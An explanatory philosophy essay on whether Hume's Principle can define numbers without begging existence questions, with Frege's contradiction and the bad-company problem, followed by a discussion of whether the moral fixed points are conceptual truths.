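Frege decided that Hume's Principle was not an adequate definition, because it does not tell us whether the number of planets is Julius Caesar. It gives a test for whether the number of planets is the number of some other collection, but no test for whether it is a Roman general. So he identified numbers with certain classes, which he called "extensions", and he relied on an axiom about them that he called Basic Law V. This is the axiom that turned out to be contradictory:

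The extension of F = the extension of G if and only if exactly the same things are F and G.

Povich explains in *Linnebo on Analyticity and Thin Existence* that both principles are abstraction principles. Under an abstraction principle, two objects of a new kind are identical exactly when a certain relation holds between things we can already talk about. The stipulation about parallel lines and their directions is another example.

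Bertrand Russell found the contradiction in Frege's axiom. Hale and Wright derive it by defining a special property, R. A thing is R if it is the extension of some property that it does not have. For example, the extension of "planet" is not a planet, so it is R. Now let r be the extension of R itself, and ask whether r is R:

1. Suppose r is R. Then r is the extension of some property F that r does not have. F and R have the same extension, so by Basic Law V exactly the same things have them. Since r does not have F, r is not R.
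2. Suppose r is not R. Then r is the extension of a property that it does not have, namely R. So r is R.

Whichever we suppose, the opposite follows. Nothing that "the extension of" could mean would make Basic Law V true.

The axiom fails because it requires too many objects. It requires two properties to have different extensions if they differ in even one instance. With three objects, there are eight ways to choose which of them have a property, so the axiom would require eight extensions. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that there are always more such choices than objects, even when there are infinitely many objects. Hume's Principle requires far fewer objects because it assigns the same number to all properties that have, say, exactly two instances, so an infinite universe can contain enough numbers.

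Logicians have proved that Hume's Principle is consistent if second-order arithmetic is, but someone who hopes to get her knowledge of arithmetic from the principle can't rely on that proof.

### Bad company

Suppose she could somehow be certain that Hume's Principle is consistent. That would still not show that it is true, because some consistent abstraction principles contradict each other. The logician George Boolos devised a principle that conflicts with Hume's in this way, and Crispin Wright simplified it by inventing objects called "nuisances":

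The nuisance of the Fs is the same as the nuisance of the Gs if and only if finitely many things are F or G but not both.

In a finite universe, any two properties differ in only finitely many instances, so they all have the same nuisance. Any one object can serve as that nuisance, which makes the principle true. But the principle can't be true in an infinite universe. By Cantor's theorem, there are more ways to select some of the objects than there are objects. If we group together the selections that differ in only finitely many members, each group contains only as many selections as there are objects. So there are still more groups than objects, but each group needs a different object as its nuisance.

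| | Finitely many objects | Infinitely many objects |
|---|---|---|
| Hume's Principle | Cannot be true | Can be true |
| The nuisance principle | Can be true | Cannot be true |

Neither principle contradicts itself, and both have the form that Hale and Wright recommend for a definition. But if "there are" means the same in both, they can't both succeed, because one requires infinitely many objects and the other rules this out. Philosophers call this the bad-company problem. Someone who declares the nuisance principle true could search forever without finding a contradiction, so failing to find one would not show that the declaration had succeeded.

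Wright answers that the nuisance principle is not conservative. It implies that there are only finitely many stars, which is a question for astronomers, whereas Hume's Principle has no implications for how many stars there are. This is a good reason to reject the nuisance principle. But Alan Weir later described pairs of abstraction principles that are each conservative yet conflict with each other, because they require the universe to have different infinite sizes, so conservativeness does not guarantee truth either.

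One way to deal with Weir's examples is to accept a conservative principle only if it is compatible with every other conservative principle. Hume's Principle does well by this standard, since it can be true in an infinite universe of any size. Mathematicians show this by comparing infinite sizes in set theory, which is a much stronger theory than arithmetic. Hale and Wright can say that a speaker need not carry out this test, as long as her definition would pass it. But then she is relying on a fact about infinite universes that she didn't establish by defining "the number of".

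### Field's extra "if"

Hartry Field thinks that no combination of logic and definitions can show that anything exists. He therefore denies that Hume's Principle is a conceptual truth, and would accept only a conditional version:

If there are numbers, then the number of Fs equals the number of Gs if and only if the Fs and the Gs pair off one to one.

Like the Carnap conditional for "phlogiston", this does not assume that the things it describes exist, so a person who doubts that there are any numbers can accept it. For the same reason, nobody can prove from it that any number exists, so it does not give Hale and Wright the proof they want.

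Hale and Wright object that Field's "if" clause contains the word "numbers", which Hume's Principle was supposed to explain. If the principle doesn't define the word, Field needs another account of what he is doubting. They also suggest that he could reply by using an inverse Carnap conditional: if there is such a thing as the number of a collection, it satisfies Hume's Principle. He could then state what numbers must be like without claiming that there are any.

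They then ask why anyone should want the extra condition. A physicist needs it because an experiment might show that there are no electrons. But if Hume's Principle is conservative, no experiment can count against it. And nobody could find that the knives and plates pair off but differ in number, because the principle is the only test of whether two numbers are the same.

Hale and Wright also deny that Field's condition is needed to avoid arrogance. On their view, Hume's Principle states what it would take for a statement about numbers to be true, without declaring that numbers exist. The statement is then true only if the knives and plates pair off. They say Field has added "a condition too many", because the principle is already conditional. By contrast, they think it would be arrogant to declare the Dedekind–Peano axioms true directly, because those axioms require infinitely many numbers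 outright.

Hale and Wright anticipate the complaint that this is no real contrast, since Hume's Principle also can't be true unless there are infinitely many things. They first ask how anyone could know that the numbers never run out. Perhaps nobody knows. Perhaps people just see that it is true, but this explains very little, and people understood and used numbers long before anyone wrote down the axioms. Hale and Wright prefer to say that we know it because it follows from a deeper principle about what numbers are. They add that people who stipulate this principle don't thereby stipulate everything that follows from it. Similarly, the people who made up the rules of chess couldn't have simply decreed that a king and a bishop can't force checkmate.

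The chess example shows that a stipulation can have consequences that people must discover. However, Hume's Principle commits us to more than its conditional form suggests. "If anyone singly perpetrated these killings, it was Jack the Ripper" is safe to stipulate because there might not have been a single killer. But Hume's Principle makes the existence of 0 depend on whether the things that are not identical with themselves pair off with themselves. Logic guarantees that they do, so the principle implies that 0 exists whatever the world is like. Basic Law V has the same conditional form, and it is inconsistent.

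So it still seems reasonable for Field to ask whether any objects behave as Hume's Principle says. Hale and Wright think that in asking this, Field is treating numbers too much like planets, as though we could define number well and then find that there were none.

### Does "there are numbers" demand anything more?

The dispute depends on whether the truth of a statement about numbers requires more of the world than the truth of the statement about pairing that entails it. Amie Thomasson thinks it does not, because whatever makes a claim true is enough to make true anything it analytically entails. So if "There are particles arranged in the shape of a table" analytically entails "There is a table", the table's existence requires nothing beyond the arranged particles. In *Analyticity and Ontology*, deRosset (2013) grants the entailment but argues that the table's existence can still be a substantial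 further fact. One of his counterexamples uses an invented term, "priman being", which expresses the property of being human if there are more than seven billion humans, and the property of being a prime number otherwise. Since there are infinitely many primes, "There are more than seven billion priman beings" is bound to be true. But there are more than seven billion humans, so the term expresses being human, and deRosset concludes that the sentence requires something of the world that arithmetic doesn't. Povich defends the analytic account against another critic, Øystein Linnebo, who thinks that facts about pairing suffice for facts about numbers but does not explain this by analyticity. Povich describes several ways in which the truth of "2 exists" might require nothing of the world. On Thomasson's view, for example, the sentence expresses a rule for using concepts rather than describing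 anything.

Horden (2015) replies in *Devious Stipulations* that deRosset's stipulation can be understood in two ways. If the size of the human population determines which meaning "priman being" gets, then the term now means "human being", and nobody can infer from arithmetic that there are seven billion of those. If the term instead means the whole either-or condition, the inference works, but its conclusion no longer requires that any humans exist. DeRosset's example seems to need both readings at once. The man who used a stick to define "one meter" faced a similar choice between an informative sentence and one he could know by definition.

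Horden's reply is convincing about priman beings, but it doesn't show that the existence of numbers requires nothing beyond pairing. In the universe of three objects, the objects can be paired off with themselves, yet there are too few of them to be the numbers. Hale and Wright could reply that no such universe is possible, because the numbers would exist there too. But this reply works only if Hume's Principle is true, which the speaker wanted her definition to establish.

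An old objection to existence claims of this kind is that people could adopt rules that imply "God exists" without bringing a god into being. Povich accepts Jared Warren's reply that, as with the sentences of Tonklish, the new rules would make "God exists" true in that language, but it would not mean there what it means in English. This removes the absurdity, but it also means that before people can learn anything from a declared existence claim, they have to check that it still expresses what they wanted to know.

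### Moral fixed points

As moral nonnaturalists, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau believe in moral truths that natural facts alone do not make true. Critics ask how people could know such truths, given that evolution and culture have shaped their moral beliefs and that they disagree so much. They also ask why moral facts are necessarily connected with natural ones, so that two acts alike in every natural respect can't differ in whether they are wrong.

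Cuneo and Shafer-Landau try to answer these questions by arguing that some moral truths are conceptual truths. They call them "the moral fixed points", and their examples include:

- Slaughtering another person for recreation is wrong.
- Humiliating people just for pleasure is wrong.
- There is some moral reason to help people in distress if helping is very easy and costs very little.
- Other people's interests sometimes matter more, morally, than our own.

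They use "wrong" to mean that there is something wrong with the act, even if other considerations could outweigh that. They also limit the fixed points to creatures like us in a world like ours, in case there could be a world where, for example, people who were killed soon came back to life.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think of concepts as abstract ways of thinking about things, which exist whether or not anyone uses them. Each concept has an essence that determines what it applies to. The proposition that slaughtering people for recreation is wrong is a conceptual truth if it is part of the essence of *wrong* that whatever satisfies *recreational slaughter* must also satisfy *wrong*. On their view, nobody declared these truths. They distinguish conceptual truths, which are propositions, from analytic truths, which are sentences. There may be conceptual truths that no language has the words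 to express.

They give four signs that a proposition is a conceptual truth. If it is true, it is necessarily true. It helps to mark out a subject, so that anyone who rejected it would seem to be talking about something else. People who have the concepts are bewildered when someone denies it, and they can know it a priori by understanding those concepts. A conceptual truth does not have to be obvious. One of their examples, that a justified true belief may fall short of knowledge, was far from evident to philosophers before 1963.

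If the fixed points are conceptual truths, evolution could have led people only so far astray about morality, because creatures who rejected most of the fixed points would not be thinking about morality at all. Moral disagreement would be similarly limited. The concepts would also explain the connection between slaughter and wrongness, so it would no longer be a mystery.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also use their view to explain the mistake of the nihilist, who denies every fixed point. The killing of a child may horrify him and even seem wrong to him, but he believes that nothing really is wrong. They say that he has a conceptual deficiency. He may lack the concept *wrong* or grasp it poorly. Or something, such as a clever philosophical argument, may prevent him from acknowledging what the concept plainly implies, so they don't accuse him of contradicting himself.

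Nobody stipulates the moral fixed points, so they avoid the risk that a new word will turn out to have no meaning. But we can still ask whether the concept *wrong* applies to anything.

### If anything is wrong

Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, think that a concept can't guarantee this. They imagine a Christian who regards it as part of Christianity that God rewards benevolence. He may be right that a faith without this belief would be a different faith. But it doesn't follow from anyone's concepts that God rewards benevolence, because it doesn't follow that there is a God. At most, the concepts guarantee that if God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence. Evers and Streumer say the same about morality. The concepts can guarantee at most that:

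If anything is wrong, it is wrong to slaughter people for recreation.

A nihilist can accept this, just as a chemist who doesn't believe in phlogiston can accept the Carnap conditional for "phlogiston". He can agree that a code permitting such slaughter would not be a moral code and still say that no moral code is true.

Evers and Streumer consider the objection that "Unmarried men are bachelors" needs no such "if". They answer that the concept *bachelor* is the same as the concept *unmarried man*, so being a bachelor requires nothing more than being an unmarried man. But being rewarded by God requires more than being benevolent, since it requires that God exist. "Lupina" and "Vulcan" differ in the same way. Evers and Streumer think that being wrong, like being rewarded by God, requires something more, in this case more than being an act of slaughter.

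Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could reply that the comparison with God is unfair. Perhaps nothing further is required of the world for an act of recreational slaughter to be wrong. Evers and Streumer think this would make it too easy for acts to be wrong. They imagine an anti-moralist who has a concept *wrong-anti* instead of *wrong*. He avoids acts he judges wrong-anti and blames people who commit them. But he takes it to be a conceptual truth that it is wrong-anti to stop people from slaughtering others for recreation. If we tell him that his concept should not guide anyone, he can answer that ours should-anti not guide anyone.

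Nonnaturalists usually break this deadlock by saying that some acts really are wrong and none really are wrong-anti. But if the existence of the concept *wrong* and of ordinary acts of slaughter is enough to make some acts wrong, the existence of *wrong-anti* and of ordinary rescues seems enough to make some acts wrong-anti. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would then have trouble explaining why *wrong* is the right concept to live by.

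In their original paper, they say that the conceptual truth about slaughter does not imply that there is a property of wrongness. However, people have killed others for fun. If everything that satisfies *recreational slaughter* must also satisfy *wrong*, then those killings satisfy *wrong*, and the disputed concept and this historical fact would together show that the nihilist is mistaken.

We can see more easily how much a concept can guarantee if we separate what it takes to apply the concept from what people conclude from it, as with "boche". The concept *wrong* is supposed to apply to recreational slaughter, and many philosophers think that if an act is wrong, people have a reason not to do it, whatever they want. Some nihilists, such as Richard Joyce, deny that such reasons exist.

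Suppose someone is 80% confident that such reasons exist. If she makes them part of the concept *wrong*, she can't be more than 80% confident that slaughtering people for recreation is wrong. If she leaves them out, and *wrong* requires only that an act be of a listed kind, she can be certain that such slaughter is wrong. But she would then know only that it is one of the listed kinds, which the nihilist never denied.

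Nonnaturalists would like to say that anyone competent with moral words must have some true moral beliefs. The philosopher Preston Werner argues that if competence alone guarantees this, nonnaturalists can no longer explain why those beliefs have the full normative force they wanted morality to have.

Some concepts do guarantee that they have instances. Everything satisfies the concept *identical with itself*, so if anything exists, something satisfies it. But a thing doesn't have to meet any special condition to be identical with itself. Anyone who wants the same guarantee for *wrong* has to show that an act doesn't have to meet any special condition to be wrong either, and then explain why wrongness should matter to someone deciding what to do.

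### Is the nihilist confused?

Ingram (2015), in *The Moral Fixed Points*, is sympathetic to nonnaturalism but rejects the diagnosis that error theorists, the philosophers who defend nihilism, are conceptually deficient. Error theorists agree with nonnaturalists that a person who calls an act wrong means to attribute a nonnatural property to it. They just don't believe that any such properties exist, and that is a disagreement about the world rather than about a concept.

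Cuneo and Shafer-Landau suggest that error theorists are wrong to reject very evident moral claims on the basis of much more controversial philosophical ones. Ingram replies that philosophers in many fields do this. Some deny that time is real or that people have free will, though both claims seem very plausible. He describes how a careful person could become an error theorist. Starting from ordinary moral convictions, she looks for a theory that would vindicate them. She thinks nonnaturalism is the best candidate but finds the properties it posits too mysterious. She then tries to explain morality in natural terms and decides that this leaves out too much. She concludes that her convictions were mistaken and tries to explain why she had them. She may have made an error somewhere, but Ingram sees nothing wrong with her method.

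Kyriacou (2017) answers in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency* that Ingram has not offered another explanation of the four signs of conceptual truth. Evers and Streumer had sketched one. The error theorist can agree that the fixed points would be necessary if they were true, and knowable a priori if anyone could know them. The denial of a fixed point may bewilder people because it is emotionally hard to accept.

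Kyriacou mainly suggests that error theorists grasp the fixed points intuitively but resist them on reflection. He compares this to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls "theory-induced blindness". He says they may insist too stubbornly on a sparse scientific picture of the world, and their deficiency may be "meta-conceptual", meaning that they use the concept *wrong* competently but fail to recognise the status of the truths it involves.

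This is a more believable picture of error theorists, but it gives up much of the original diagnosis. Kyriacou accepts that they are competent with moral concepts, so competence isn't enough to make someone accept that slaughter is wrong. They are like Peter, who understands "Every vixen is a vixen" but rejects it. To show that they are blind and not simply unconvinced, Kyriacou needs a reason to think that their arguments fail, and their understanding of the word "wrong" doesn't provide one.

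### From concepts to the acts themselves

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau have since developed their view with John Bengson in a 2023 handbook chapter, "Moral Conceptual Truths", and a 2024 book, *The Moral Universe*. In the book, they still hold that the fixed points are conceptual truths, but they now also appeal to the essences of acts. On this view, the moral status of certain kinds of act is part of what those acts are, so wrongness is part of what recreational slaughter is and not only part of how we think about it.

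This gives them a better reply to the anti-moralist. If being wrong is part of what slaughter is, and being wrong-anti is no part of what a rescue is, then the two concepts are not on a par, because only the first matches how things are. The 2014 paper had set aside the question of why anyone should follow morality instead of "schmorality", a rival system that leaves out some of the fixed points. In the book, Bengson and colleagues answer that moral reasons apply to people whatever their desires, and they explain the strength of these reasons by what is fitting. For example, a person's well-being has worth, and only some ways of treating her befit that worth.

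However, the new view makes it harder to say that people know the fixed points just by having the right concepts. People had the concept of water long before chemists discovered the essence of water. Presumably people couldn't discover the moral essence of slaughter by experiment. They might discover it by thinking about what slaughter involves, as Boghossian thinks they may discover by comparing colours that nothing is red and green all over. If so, their knowledge comes from thinking about the act as well as from understanding the word "wrong".

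Philosophers were still debating these questions at a workshop on the book in October 2025. The programme for Harvard University's *Exploring The Moral Universe* (2025) includes a talk by Sarah McGrath on how people know the fixed points and one by Matt Bedke called "Moral Essence: A God of the Gaps?"
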